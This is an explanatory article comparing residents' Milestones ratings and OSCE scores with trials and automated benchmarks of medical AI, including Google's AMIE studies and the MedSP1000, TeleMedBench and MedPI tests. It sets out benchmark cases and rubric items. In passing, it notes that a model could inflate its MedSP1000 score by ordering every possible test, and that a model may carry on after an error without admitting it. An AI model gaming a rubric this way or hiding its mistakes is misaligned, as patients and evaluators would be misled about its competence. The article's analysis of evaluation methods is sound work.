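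The program also reports the levels to the ACGME in the middle and at the end of each academic year. According to Edgar and colleagues, the ACGME receives more than 3.6 million ratings every six months, covering more than 150,000 trainees.

Ratings can go down as well as up. The ACGME's possible reasons for a drop include an earlier rating that was too generous and a serious act by the resident. If a resident spends six months on research and there is nothing new to judge, the ACGME recommends carrying over her previous ratings, so a level reported in June may describe what she could do the previous autumn. Committees can also misjudge residents, and researchers have found racial gaps in the ratings and suspiciously many residents with the same level in every subcompetency.

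### Level 4 is a goal

The Milestones have no equivalent of an OSCE's pass mark. The ACGME set Level 4 as a goal for graduation but does not require residents to reach it, and the program director decides whether a resident is ready to graduate. Edgar and colleagues confirm that not all residents reach Level 4 by the end of training. The original transitional-year Milestones set the goal at Level 3 instead, perhaps because those residents train for only a year before moving on.

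Level 4 is the goal for graduating residents, but the ACGME does not require it. The council's main purpose is to help residents improve, and for that it needs committees to rate them honestly. If every resident needed Level 4 to graduate, a committee that liked a resident at Level 3 would have a strong reason to round up, and the resident would lose feedback that could have helped her. To reduce the pressure on programs too, the council promised in 2015 not to judge them by the levels of individual residents.

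Programs probably still face some pressure to rate graduating residents highly. Boatright and colleagues found that racial gaps in ratings narrowed during the final year, and they suggest that programs may feel compelled to rate residents as ready for unsupervised practice to justify graduating them. The data could have other explanations. If this one is right, final ratings partly reflect a decision the program has already made, which is another reason to heed the ACGME's warning against using the Milestones alone for high-stakes decisions.

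### Months and minutes

Maya's checklist score of 60% was based on eight minutes with one patient, while her milestone level, halfway between 2 and 3, is based on months of work with many patients. Both could be accurate even if one were high and the other low. For example, she might take excellent histories but work slowly, so she runs out of time at an OSCE station but rarely on the ward.

The milestone level is useful for describing Maya because it covers what she does when nobody has arranged a test, including on busy nights, and can take account of whether she learns from her mistakes. But it is a poor basis for comparing her with Ben. In an OSCE, both of them meet the same Mr. Hall. As residents, they treat whoever arrives, and if Ben's patients are sicker and his supervisors stricter, his lower level may be weak evidence of who is the better doctor. A milestone level is also harder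 to verify than a checklist. A second examiner can watch a video of the OSCE to check whether Maya asked about medicines, but can't go back and observe her six months on a ward.

A medical AI's score on a set of graded consultations is therefore much closer to Maya's 60% than to her milestone level, even if the criteria are sorted under the six competencies. The ACGME says it designed the Milestones only for evaluating residents in accredited programs and not to be relevant "in any other context".

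### Does competence grow in this order?

Any scale like this assumes that people usually acquire lower-level skills before higher-level ones. UConn Health (2025) traces the levels to the Dreyfus model, named after brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus. In that model, beginners follow explicit rules, while experts mostly recognize what a situation requires.

The model makes a general progression plausible, but it does not show where in that progression a particular skill belongs. Upstate Medical University's *The Curricular Milestones (CMs)* sets out a more detailed scheme for internal medicine, with an expected month for each step in history taking. Residents should use secondary sources such as family and pharmacies by month 9, pick up subtle details by month 18 and act as role models by month 30. The transitional-year scale lists those steps in the same order, though the ACGME now says there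 is no set time for reaching any level.

But the two schemes differ on when a resident should learn to take a focused history. In the Upstate scheme, a resident should take an efficient history, guided by hypotheses about the diagnosis, by month 6, before any of the other steps. On the transitional-year scale, a focused history comes at Level 4, after a comprehensive one. Both orders are reasonable, since a beginner may need to ask everything before she can tell what to leave out, or may do better learning from the start to ask questions for a reason.

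The ACGME did not treat the order as proven when it introduced the scales. *The Transitional Year Milestone Project* said that the council would need data on residents' performance to determine whether the milestones were at the right levels. Edgar and colleagues have since reported that residents in all specialties generally move up the levels during training. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence for the order, because the committees that rate residents know how long each has been training and may expect progress. Even if the ratings were perfectly accurate, the rise would show that residents improve without establishing that they learn to be thorough before they learn to be focused.

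The assumption matters most for someone whose skills are uneven. A resident might take excellent, focused histories but never think to call the pharmacy. She does what Level 4 describes but has not mastered Level 2, so her committee must give her either a low level that hides her strength or a high one that hides the gap. Such residents are probably uncommon because residents share much of their training, but an AI system learns very differently and could easily have similarly uneven skills.

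## How has AI performed against doctors in OSCE-style trials?

Google ran all the main trials. Since 2024, it has tested successive versions of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a system that runs on Google's large language models, by having AMIE and practicing doctors consult with the same standardized patients. AMIE has outperformed the doctors every time, but the significance of these results depends on the conditions the doctors worked under, which Google has changed from trial to trial.

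### Two chats with the same patient

*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) reports the first trial, which kept the OSCE's cases and actors but ran the exam by text chat. Each actor played a case twice in random order, once with the AI system AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care physicians. Each chat could last up to 20 minutes. Nobody told the actors which chat was with AMIE, and both AMIE and the physicians were told not to reveal whether they were human.

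After each chat, AMIE or the doctor listed three to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and recommended tests, treatment and follow-up. The actor rated the conversation. A specialist in the relevant field then judged both transcripts and both sets of answers without knowing which were AMIE's.

The final version, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature*. It reported an expanded trial, with 159 cases instead of 149 and three specialists judging each case instead of one. AMIE's diagnoses were significantly more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists rated AMIE significantly higher than the doctors on 30 of 32 scales, and the actors did so on 25 of 26. The specialists found no significant difference between AMIE and the doctors in how often they made things up or how well they judged which patients needed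 care beyond the chat.

To find out why AMIE diagnosed better, Tu and colleagues also had it diagnose the patients from transcripts of the doctors' chats. It did about as well as it had from its own chats, and better than the doctors had. The doctors had apparently collected enough information but interpreted it less well than AMIE did. An AI grader scored this comparison, but its scores matched the specialists' fairly closely elsewhere in the trial.

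This version of AMIE ran on PaLM 2, a language model that Google replaced long ago, so its scores are now mostly of historical interest. The setup, including the rating scales, has lasted much longer.

### Where the scales come from

Tu and colleagues built their scales from three British and international sources, then revised them after talking to clinicians and OSCE examiners in four countries.

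| Scale | Original source | What the actor rates | What the physician evaluator rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GMCPQ (General Medical Council Patient Questionnaire) | A form on which patients in the UK give feedback about their own doctor | The whole form, including politeness, listening and explaining | Nothing |
| PACES (Practical Assessment of Clinical Examination Skills) | A practical exam from the UK's Royal College of Physicians | How well the doctor handled the patient's concerns and welfare | The same, plus history taking and the clarity of explanations |
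| PCCBP (Patient-Centered Communication Best Practice) | A review of good practice in medical interviews | Whether the doctor built a relationship, mostly as yes-or-no items | The relationship, plus skills such as shared decision making |

The evaluators also judge the diagnoses and the management plan on a separate form.

Because the researchers adapted the items, a high score on the PACES scale is not a result on the PACES exam. Most of the items are global ratings, which style can affect. AMIE's replies were much longer than the doctors' and more neatly structured. Tu and colleagues suggest that this may have looked like extra effort and so raised its ratings for empathy. The items also overlap, since an actor who enjoyed a conversation will probably rate it higher for politeness, listening and trust. AMIE's 25 wins out of 26 are therefore weaker evidence than they would be if the items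 were independent.

### Pictures, supervisors and return visits

Google's next trials each made the task more like medical practice in one respect, while everyone continued to type.

The first change was to let patients send files. For *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning*, Saab, Freyberg and colleagues (2025) wrote 105 cases involving photos of skin conditions, heart tracings and documents such as lab reports. The patient actor sent a file only if AMIE or the doctor requested it, so the test also covered knowing what to ask for. Nine new scales covered skills such as noticing a poor-quality image, interpreting images and explaining the findings to the patient. Eighteen specialists rated AMIE above the doctors on seven of these scales and on 29 of 32 others.

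The second change was to take away AMIE's authority to give advice. Because diagnosing and treating people is a regulated activity, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) limited AMIE's conversation with the patient to taking a history. AMIE then wrote up the case, proposed a diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient. An experienced physician could edit all of this before approving it, or could contact the patient directly.

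In 60 cases, two groups of clinicians worked under the same restriction. One was primary care physicians with less than five years of independent practice, and the other was nurse practitioners and physician assistants. AMIE did better than both groups on most measures. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants also outscored the physicians on many of them. They had more years of experience on average, and Vedadi and colleagues suggest they may have been more used to this kind of restricted interview. If so, the scores partly reflected how comfortable clinicians were with the rules. Few doctors have to interview a patient without giving advice, and Vedadi and colleagues say their study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

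The third change was to add follow-up visits. In *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*, Liévin, Palepu and colleagues (2026) gave each of 100 patients three visits, with new symptoms and test results along the way. The paper came out in June 2026, but its version of AMIE ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model than either 2025 trial used. Specialists judged AMIE's overall plan appropriate in 95% of cases at the first visit and 98% at the third, compared with 72% and 81% for the 21 doctors.

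The widest gap was in the precision of treatment recommendations, which were specific enough in 96% of first visits for AMIE and 62% for the doctors. A precise recommendation includes the name of the antibiotic, the dose and the number of days, rather than just "prescribe an antibiotic". Liévin and colleagues point out that the trial lacked the software doctors normally use to order drugs, which often fills in standard doses. They expect this software would help AMIE, but it would presumably help the doctors more, since they wrote most of the imprecise prescriptions.

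AMIE's treatments also followed British clinical guidelines more closely than the doctors' did at all three visits, but this advantage is harder to interpret. The researchers designed the cases around these guidelines, gave AMIE and the doctors access to them, and had specialists rate how well each plan followed them. The doctors worked in Canada and India, where they may not have used these guidelines much. Liévin and colleagues also acknowledge that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do. A scale that rewards following guidelines could penalize expertise, much as OSCE checklists sometimes do.

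### The video trial

By 2026, the obvious objection to these results was that doctors do not normally consult patients by text. The August 2026 trial by Nagda and colleagues used video calls instead.

AMIE had to talk, reason and watch at the same time, so Google divided the work among three components. One speaks to the patient and receives only the last five seconds of video. A second plans what to ask next. The third monitors the call for clinical signs and keeps a running list, so AMIE can still consider a cough from the start of the call several minutes later. In simulated consultations, AMIE took an average of 2.6 seconds to reply, compared with 21.4 seconds for an earlier audio-visual system.

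Fifteen actors played the patients in 100 cases written by a Canadian organization that runs OSCEs and checked by US physicians. Each case involved three consultations, one with AMIE by video, one with AMIE by text and one with a primary care physician by video. Ten physicians, on average 4.5 years out of residency, shared the physician consultations. Another 20 physicians, on average 15 years out of residency, evaluated the recordings and written answers, and the same evaluator judged all three consultations for a case.

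The evaluators scored each case on the general scales and a 20-point checklist, with half points for partly met criteria. One case is Maria Lopez, a 38-year-old office administrator who has had a dull ache in her upper stomach for a week. She has been taking ibuprofen almost every day for her knee but mentions this only if asked. She probably has gastritis, an inflamed stomach lining, and the ibuprofen may well have caused it. Her checklist has six points for history taking, including one for asking about her medicines. It has four points each for observation and examination, for diagnostic reasoning, and for treatment, and two points for communication.

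| Part of the checklist | AMIE by video | AMIE by text | Doctors by video |
|---|---|---|---|
| History taking | 86% | 85% | 78% |
| Perception and examination | 74% | 41% | 47% |
| Clinical reasoning and diagnosis | 90% | 87% | 76% |
| Treatment and management | 79% | 78% | 67% |
| Communication and education | 85% | 80% | 68% |
| **Overall** | **83%** | **75%** | **68%** |

AMIE's lead over the doctors by video is statistically significant in every row and largest for perception and examination. If the other 99 checklists divide their points as Maria's does, that part accounts for more than a third of the overall lead, and without it AMIE would be about 12 points ahead instead of 15.

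The doctors could see the patient and scored 47% on this part, while the text version of AMIE scored 41% without seeing anything. Some of the criteria may be hard to meet for a doctor who doesn't say what they observe. For example, one of Maria's points is for assessing her visible discomfort. If a doctor looks at her, decides she is not in much pain and moves on, the evaluator has little evidence of that assessment unless the doctor mentions it in the written answers.

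But the doctors also did less to guide patients through a physical examination, such as having them press on their own abdomen. On a general scale for this skill, AMIE scored 72% by video and the doctors 39%. These percentages are converted from average ratings on a five-point scale. AMIE's average was just below "good", and the doctors' was about halfway between "poor" and "fair". Nagda and colleagues think the doctors may have been following their habits from in-person practice, where they talk to the patient first and then do the examination themselves.

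The value of the extra examining is unclear. In this trial, it earned AMIE many points but barely affected its diagnoses. AMIE put the correct diagnosis first in 91% of cases by video and 90% by text. Nagda and colleagues note that they did not design the cases to be impossible to diagnose by text, and that AMIE's diagnostic scores may be approaching the ceiling. They say more research is needed on whether these examinations justify the patient's time and effort.

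The doctors ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77% of cases, significantly less often than AMIE. They included it in their top three in 90% of cases, compared with 98% for AMIE, but that difference could be due to chance. The evaluators judged AMIE's tests and treatments appropriate more often than the doctors', by 11 percentage points for both, but neither difference was significant.

AMIE made some mistakes that a doctor probably would not. One patient moved the left knee instead of the right, and AMIE did not notice. It could not interrupt a patient who was doing an examination wrongly, and its silences made some actors wonder whether the call had dropped. In separate automated tests, it scored 24% on recognizing tremors and 3% on nystagmus, a rapid flickering of the eyes. The trial was a poor test of such weaknesses because its cases left out signs that actors cannot fake.

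### Did typing hold the doctors back?

The video trial's abstract overstates the evidence that the actors preferred the doctors for building rapport and partnership. It reports a preference on both, but neither difference was statistically significant, according to the body of the paper. The doctors scored 82% for rapport and AMIE scored 81%. For partnership, the doctors scored 74% and AMIE scored 66%.

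The actors distinguished little between AMIE and the doctors by video. They rated both on 26 items from the same three scales as in the first trial. AMIE was significantly ahead on 25 of the 26 in the first trial, when everyone typed, but by video it was significantly ahead only on assessing the patient's condition and explaining it.

The trials used different doctors and different numbers of cases, so the change to video may not be the whole explanation. But Google had rebuilt AMIE on much newer models, which should have increased its lead. The simplest explanation is that patients like doctors much better when the doctors can talk to them.

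A small pilot before the main video trial tested this more directly. AMIE and the doctors each handled 20 cases in three ways, and an AI grader scored the transcripts and written answers against the checklists.

| Medium | AMIE | Doctors | AMIE's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 72% | 56% | 17 points |
| Audio | 74% | 67% | 7 points |
| Video | 80% | 69% | 11 points |

Moving from text to speech added 11 points to the doctors' average and about one to AMIE's. The doctors' score for history taking alone rose from 58% to 78%. With only 20 cases, these figures have wide margins of error. Still, the pilot suggests that the text trials exaggerated AMIE's lead over doctors working normally, and that typing explained only part of that lead.

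Tu and colleagues themselves warned that their study did not represent normal medical practice, and that doctors might have done better with proper training in the format. They chose text because people usually communicate with language models that way, and they gave the doctors two practice sessions. Text is a sensible format for finding out what a chatbot can do, but it is much less suitable for finding out whether the chatbot is better than a doctor.

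### How the trials differ from a real OSCE

None of these trials set a pass mark, so their results are only relative. A reader cannot tell whether AMIE's 83% would be a pass or the doctors' 68% a fail. This matters because all ten doctors were board-certified, yet they averaged below "fair" at guiding an examination. Either they were bad at something important or the scale required something that doctors do not normally do by video. A medical school would try to settle this with the Angoff method. Borderline regression would not have worked case by case, because each case in the video trial had only three consultations.

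In the video trial, AMIE saw all 100 patients, while the ten doctors divided them up. The trial therefore compared one system with the average of a small group, and another ten doctors might have scored differently.

Blinding was imperfect too. The first trial was officially double-blind, but an actor or specialist could have recognised AMIE's replies because they were long and tidy. In the video consultations, AMIE's synthetic voice revealed that it was a machine. The researchers had asked the doctors to turn their cameras off because AMIE had no face and the doctors' appearance might have affected the ratings. Nagda and colleagues accept that this may have lowered the doctors' ratings for rapport, since eye contact and facial expressions help to build trust. Poor blinding could also have put AMIE at a disadvantage. They cite research in which people described their symptoms less well when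 they believed they were talking to a chatbot, although actors with a script should be less prone to this.

Google built AMIE, designed the trials and reported the results, and its parent company, Alphabet, funded the video trial. An outside organization wrote the cases for that trial, and outside physicians judged the consultations without being told the source. These precautions reduce the risk of biased marking but do less to limit Google's influence over what the exam rewards.

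While building the video version of AMIE, Google's team tested it repeatedly on 20 earlier cases with similar checklists and worked on making it more proactive about examinations. It then did best, relative to the doctors, on examinations. This is legitimate, and a system that examines patients more readily may be better. But AMIE had far more opportunity to practice for the checklist than the doctors, who had a 20-case pilot to get used to the format. Other researchers cannot easily check how much the extra practice mattered, because Google has not released AMIE. The company cites the risk of people using it unsupervised for medical purposes, and says it will work with outside partners to validate it. It also says that AMIE is not ready for use with patients.

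### A comparison from outside Google

*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya et al., September 2026) compared eight doctors in Poland with five AI systems. This trial was not independent either, because six of the nine authors are affiliated with the company behind its main subject, a commercial medical AI called Doctorina. It was also less like an OSCE than Google's trials, because o3, an older OpenAI model, played the patients in place of actors. The model answered typed questions in Polish from a fixed set of facts about each of 150 invented cases.

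| Candidate | Correct main diagnosis | Choice of tests (0–100) | Initial treatment (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Doctors | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

The company had several chances to help its own product, whether or not it meant to. The reviewers could see whose answers they were rating. Doctorina was run four times, and the development lead's records determined which two runs counted. The main results come from the run with fewer technical failures of those two. Choosing it over the other made little difference, since Doctorina's lead over the doctors in diagnosis was 25 points in the chosen run and 23.7 in the other. Nkansah and colleagues disclose all of this and recommend blinded reviewers and a broader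 sample of doctors for the next study.

The scores of the four general-purpose models are perhaps more informative, since the company had no obvious reason to inflate its competitors' scores. Their only instruction about how to behave was to pretend to be a doctor and consult a patient, and all four scored higher than the doctors in every column, though Gemini's lead in treatment was tiny. A good general model may now do most of what specialized systems do. Doctorina's lead over Kimi in diagnosis was small enough to be chance. Similarly, when Liévin and colleagues at Google added AMIE's extra machinery to the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash, their automated tests showed little or no improvement.

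In 23 cases, Doctorina named the right condition but scored below "good" for its tests, its treatment or both. This is a reason to be careful with trials whose main result is diagnostic accuracy.

The doctors worked under hard conditions, and anything that held them back would have made all five AI systems look better by comparison. Each doctor typed through 30 consultations in about six hours, which leaves 12 minutes per patient, including the time to write up a diagnosis and plan, and could not look anything up. On the cases each doctor saw, Doctorina's lead in diagnosis ranged from 7 percentage points over one doctor to 47 over another, so the size of the headline result depended heavily on which eight doctors took part in Warsaw that day.

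## How have standardized-patient cases been turned into automated tests of AI?

The Warsaw trial used a language model in place of actors, but it still needed eight doctors, as well as people to rate the answers. Other tests automate the whole exam because, as *MEDPI* (Fajardo, Proniakin and colleagues, 2026) argues, exams with actors are too expensive to use for more than occasional audits.

### The common design

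In most of these tests, one language model plays the doctor, another plays the patient and a third grades the consultation. Mr. Hall's chest pain station could become a test like this. The AI doctor would get the information a student reads before entering the room, perhaps only that a 58-year-old man has tightness in his chest. The AI patient would answer questions from Mr. Hall's script. Some tests add an *environment controller*, a program that supplies information a patient could not, such as the result of a heart tracing. At the end, the AI grader would read the transcript and mark each rubric item as met or missed.

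Each program should receive only its own part of the case. If the model being tested were given the rubric, it could work through it the way Ben works through his list of questions. An AI patient with the rubric might volunteer facts the doctor was supposed to ask for.

Some tests also grade the AI patient. In *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026), the AI grader scores the doctor against a checklist, then checks which facts from the script came up in the patient's replies and how well those replies fit the questions. This helps separate the doctor's mistakes from the patient's, which makes a low score easier to interpret.

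### Early versions

CRAFT-MD, published in 2025, was mainly a test of diagnosis. It compared how well models diagnosed patients from written case summaries and from dialogue, according to *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

*MedQA-CS* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) stays closer to a real exam. It adapts 44 practice cases for Step 2 Clinical Skills, a former part of the US licensing exam in which each student saw 12 standardized patients. The model must question the patient, choose and justify physical examinations, explain its conclusions to the patient and list possible diagnoses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, averaging about 62 out of 100 at a time when leading models scored above 90 on MedQA, though all of these models are now old.

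Yao and colleagues divided the 44 cases in MedQA-CS into 1,667 separate prompts, so the test is less like a consultation than it sounds. The grader compares each question the model writes for the patient with a bank of expected questions, so a perceptive question missing from the bank earns no marks. OSCE checklists have the same weakness. But the model also loses marks for unnecessary physical examinations, a useful rule that many checklists lack.

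The third early test, OpenAI's HealthBench, has no simulated patient. It gives a model a conversation that has already begun and scores only the next reply. Its main contribution was the scoring method, in which each conversation has its own written criteria and a language model checks the reply against them. This makes it possible to grade free-text replies when there is no single correct answer. According to The Decoder's *openai says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.60 in 2025, nearly twice the 0.32 scored by GPT-4o in August 2024. OpenAI also compared models with physicians but warned that doctors do not usually answer medical questions in the style of a chatbot.

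### Building MedSP1000

MedSP1000, which Liang and colleagues introduced in June 2026, combines criteria like HealthBench's with complete consultations. It is the test that includes the pregnant woman who wanted advice about fish. Its cases come from MedEdPORTAL, a free library of peer-reviewed teaching materials for medical schools. Educators had already written the patients' scripts and the scoring criteria, so the main job was to convert a disorderly collection of documents into a form a computer could run.

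A search for standardized-patient and simulation cases found 1,073 articles. Liang and colleagues dropped 56 because they depended on images, audio or other material that a text-based test could not use. They gave the rest to Codex, an AI agent running on GPT-5.5, which classified 613 as suitable for a text simulation. Many of these articles contained several scenarios, so the final test has 1,638 cases.

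For each case, Codex made four copies of the relevant documents, one each for the tested model, the AI patient, the environment controller and the grader, and deleted from each copy whatever its reader should not see. In one case, a doctor realizes that he should not have prescribed metformin to a diabetic patient whose blood test suggests poor kidney function. The tested model's copy describes the situation and the doctor's task, which is to explain to the patient what happened and what comes next. Codex removed from this copy the learning objectives, which include taking responsibility and offering an apology, because they would reveal what the grader was looking for.

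Codex then copied the educators' scoring criteria word for word, which produced 24,602 rubric items, or about 15 per case. It assigned each item to one of the ACGME's six core competencies. For example, asking about symptoms counts as patient care, interpreting a test result as medical knowledge, and requesting a specialist consultation as systems-based practice.

Twelve clinicians checked 100 of the cases, with two rating each case independently. They rated the construction of the cases an average of 4.78 on a five-point scale. They also read a completed simulation of each case and rated such things as whether the AI patient kept to its role and whether the grader's decisions were right. Nearly 98% of those ratings were 4 or 5.

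These ratings suggest that the programs followed the source material. They are weaker evidence about the number of mistakes, because a clinician could reasonably give a 4 to a simulation in which the grader got one of 15 items wrong. The clinicians also judged the AI patients from transcripts and did not compare them with human actors playing the same cases.

### A stroke, item by item

One of the published cases shows how the scoring works. A 68-year-old man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, has suddenly developed slurred speech and weakness on his right side. He can barely communicate, so a relative helps answer questions.

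In its first turn, GPT-5.5 introduces itself, asks when the patient was last normal, and orders a brain scan, blood tests and a standard examination of stroke severity. The environment controller replies with the findings, including high blood pressure and very low blood sugar. Low blood sugar can mimic a stroke, so GPT-5.5 corrects it and continues. Over the next few turns, it lowers the blood pressure, learns that the scan shows a clot and no bleeding, and finds that the patient's warfarin is having too little effect to rule out a clot-dissolving drug. It gives the drug in the seventh turn, then hands the patient over to the team that will remove the clot.

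The AI grader compared the transcript with the educators' 25 items.

| Competency | Items met | One of the items |
|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 13 of 14 | Asks the family about reasons not to give the clot-dissolving drug |
| Medical knowledge | 4 of 4 | Reviews the brain scan |
| Systems-based practice | 2 of 2 | Requests an intensive care bed and asks about resuscitation wishes |
| Interpersonal and communication skills | 4 of 5 | Updates the patient and family |
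| **Total** | **23 of 25 (92%)** | |

GPT-5.5 lost one point for failing to explain the drug's risks, benefits and alternatives before giving it, a serious omission because the drug can cause fatal bleeding. It lost the other for starting a blood pressure drug, labetalol, at 20 mg when the rubric required 10 mg. That decision is more debatable, because US stroke guidelines have long allowed a first dose of 10 to 20 mg. The rubric gave both the same weight, though few doctors would consider them equally important.

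Some points were also easier for a language model to earn than for a student. GPT-5.5 received credit for being physically at the bedside within five minutes. It also received credit for examining the severity of the stroke, though it only had to name the examination and wait for the controller to return the findings, while a student at an OSCE station would have had to perform it. Yao and colleagues place their test at the "shows how" level of Miller's pyramid, but "knows how" seems a better description when a model only has to name an examination.

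### What the seven models scored

GPT-5.5 did much better on the stroke case than on most others. The table shows the percentage of items each model completed, overall and then by competency.

| Model | All items | Patient care | Medical knowledge | Systems-based practice | Communication | Practice-based learning | Professionalism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.4 | 67.7 | 53.4 | 56.7 | 56.2 | 25.8 | 66.6 |
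| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.4 | 62.9 | 53.7 | 48.6 | 55.4 | 29.8 | 62.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.6 | 63.1 | 49.9 | 47.1 | 54.8 | 29.6 | 61.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.7 | 60.6 | 48.4 | 47.3 | 52.9 | 27.0 | 60.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 51.5 | 55.6 | 45.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 27.5 | 60.1 |
| Baichuan-M3 | 40.0 | 47.9 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 37.2 | 17.1 | 46.4 |
| MedGemma | 39.5 | 44.6 | 33.6 | 29.2 | 39.1 | 19.0 | 43.9 |

Baichuan-M3 and MedGemma, the two models with specialized medical training, came last by a wide margin. Liang and colleagues suggest that their developers optimized them too heavily for written questions. Yao and colleagues also found that medical training made models worse at following the instructions of a clinical exam. But the specialized models in MedSP1000 are smaller than the general models whose size is public, so their training may explain only part of the gap.

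The medical knowledge scores are strangely low for models of this generation, which do very well on written exams. The format may be part of the reason. In each turn, the tested model can speak to the patient, list its actions and signal that it has finished, but it has nowhere to write down its reasoning, and the grader gives credit only for explicit evidence. A model that considered a rare diagnosis and sensibly chose not to frighten the patient with it would therefore get no more credit than one that never thought of it.

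The format may also have contributed to GPT-5.5's poor result with the pregnant woman. GPT-5.5 gave its advice and closed the consultation in the same turn, so her last two questions probably came too late to be answered. It deserved to lose some marks, because a good doctor would have asked whether she had any questions before finishing. But in a real clinic, she could still have asked them before the doctor left.

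Among the specialties with many cases, models scored highest on average in emergency medicine (63.4%) and lowest in primary care (47.8%). Liang and colleagues think emergencies give clearer cues about what to do next. The low primary care score is worrying because the questions people bring to a chatbot are more likely to resemble primary care visits than emergencies.

Liang and colleagues tried two ways of using extra computing power to improve GPT-5.5's score on the 100 checked cases. They ran it five times on each case and took a majority vote on the main decisions, and they had five copies of it act as different specialists. Neither method improved the score by as much as one percentage point. In one case, involving a two-year-old who was hard to wake, the specialists voted three to two to end the consultation while basic emergency care was still unfinished. The grader then marked a bedside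 blood sugar test as missed, perhaps because no result came back, although the system had ordered one in its first turn.

The 60.4% total also cannot show whether GPT-5.5 did better or worse than a doctor would have, because Liang and colleagues did not give the cases to doctors. The score counts completed items, with no general penalty for unnecessary tests or treatments, so a model can raise it by ordering everything that might be on the list. Completion rates rose as consultations grew longer. Liang and colleagues attribute this to thoroughness, but a model that tried a bit of everything would produce the same pattern.

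Mistakes in the cases may also have lowered the scores. All seven models did better on the 100 cases that clinicians had checked and corrected. GPT-5.5's score rose to 64.4%, and MedGemma's rose from 39.5% to 49.0%. Liang and colleagues describe these cases as a narrower and more clearly specified set, so the higher scores could also mean the cases were easier.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro was one of the seven candidates, and it also played the patient, ran the environment and did the grading. It came third, so any bias in its own favor was not enough to put it first. Repeating the test with a different model in those three roles would be a simple way to measure how much the choice of model affects the results.

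### Can a single consultation test learning from practice?

Every model did far worse on practice-based learning and improvement, roughly the ability to learn from one's own mistakes, than on any other competency. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, completing 29.8% of the items, but the margins of error are wide, and its true rate could plausibly be from 21% to 39%.

Liang and colleagues suggest that these items require a model to reflect on its work or admit an error without being asked, which its training may not encourage. This is plausible. A model that has just given the wrong dose, for example, may continue without acknowledging the mistake.

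However, some of the items probably had little chance of being met. The instructions for sorting the rubric put debriefs, completion of learning objectives and Milestones-style evaluation tasks in this category. A debrief is a discussion that a teacher leads with a student after a simulation, but MedSP1000 ends with the last stage of the patient's illness, and no teacher appears. If an item required the candidate to take part in a debrief, every model would fail it.

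One encounter also shows little about practice-based learning, even with a human candidate such as Maya. An automated test could measure it better by giving a model feedback after one patient and checking whether the model does better with the next. MedSP1000 starts each case afresh, so its low scores are weak evidence that models cannot learn from their mistakes.

### Newer models

Nobody appears to have published MedSP1000 scores for models released since June, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The closest substitute is TeleMedBench, which Zhu and colleagues at the Chinese company Ant Group released in November 2026. At least 165 of its 996 cases come from MedEdPORTAL articles that Liang and colleagues also used.

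TeleMedBench imitates an online consultation. Its AI patients answer the doctor, but they also have an agenda of questions and worries to raise at particular moments. In one case, a patient recovering from kidney cancer surgery asks whether delaying a scan could mean finding a recurrence too late. When the doctor proposes more frequent scans, the patient starts to worry about radiation. The tested model has to address both concerns, then use software to record the plan and any orders.

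The best of the models passed only 23.4% of the public cases. To pass a case, a model has to meet separate standards for clinical decisions, conversation quality and software use in the same consultation. A model with an independent 60% chance of meeting each standard would pass about 22% of the time. The low pass rate therefore does not mean that newer models are worse than GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 was among the leaders on clinical decisions but often failed on software use.

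Zhu and colleagues also found that models that asked more questions and gave longer replies tended to make better clinical decisions but made more misleading or potentially harmful statements. They point out that longer replies contain more claims that could be wrong. MedSP1000 would reward these models' thoroughness and could easily miss their false statements unless a rubric item happened to cover them.

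### A rubric with 105 dimensions

MedPI, the test by Fajardo and colleagues, scores conversations on 105 dimensions, such as empathy, factual accuracy and whether the doctor asks one clear question at a time. Some dimensions apply to every conversation and others only to certain kinds. The grader scores each relevant dimension from 1 (clearly deficient) to 4 (exemplary), which shows degrees of quality that a list of met and missed items would not. The test has 34 scenarios, each combining a reason for the visit, such as asthma, with a goal, such as advice about medication.

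Fajardo and colleagues say the rubric is mapped to the ACGME competencies, but they do not publish the mapping. They group the dimensions into 29 categories of their own, two of which, patient care and medical knowledge, share their names with ACGME competencies. Another category covers communication, and other dimensions cover professional tone, ethics and coordination between health services, which fit professionalism and systems-based practice fairly well. No category is named for practice-based learning and improvement, and no dimension clearly tests it. The rubric therefore follows the ACGME framework loosely and covers about five of the six competencies.

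The nine models had 7,097 conversations with 366 AI patients. GPT-5 averaged between 60% and 70% of the available marks for core medical competence and did very badly on pacing and conciseness. The most prominent finding was that models were poor at differential diagnosis, or considering which conditions could explain a patient's symptoms.

That finding rests on only 24 of the 366 patients, the ones who had come for a diagnosis. All 24 had booked their visit for anxiety or depression, and the model received the reason for the visit before the conversation began. A doctor should still consider other explanations, such as an overactive thyroid in an anxious patient, but these 24 cases are a narrow basis for a general warning about how language models diagnose. Fajardo and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how closely the AI graders agree with medical experts across the 105 dimensions.

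### Competencies are not levels

MedSP1000 scores and Milestones ratings use the same six competencies, but a MedSP1000 percentage does not correspond to any of the ACGME's five levels. GPT-5.5's 66.6% for professionalism means that it completed about two thirds of the items Codex had put in that category.

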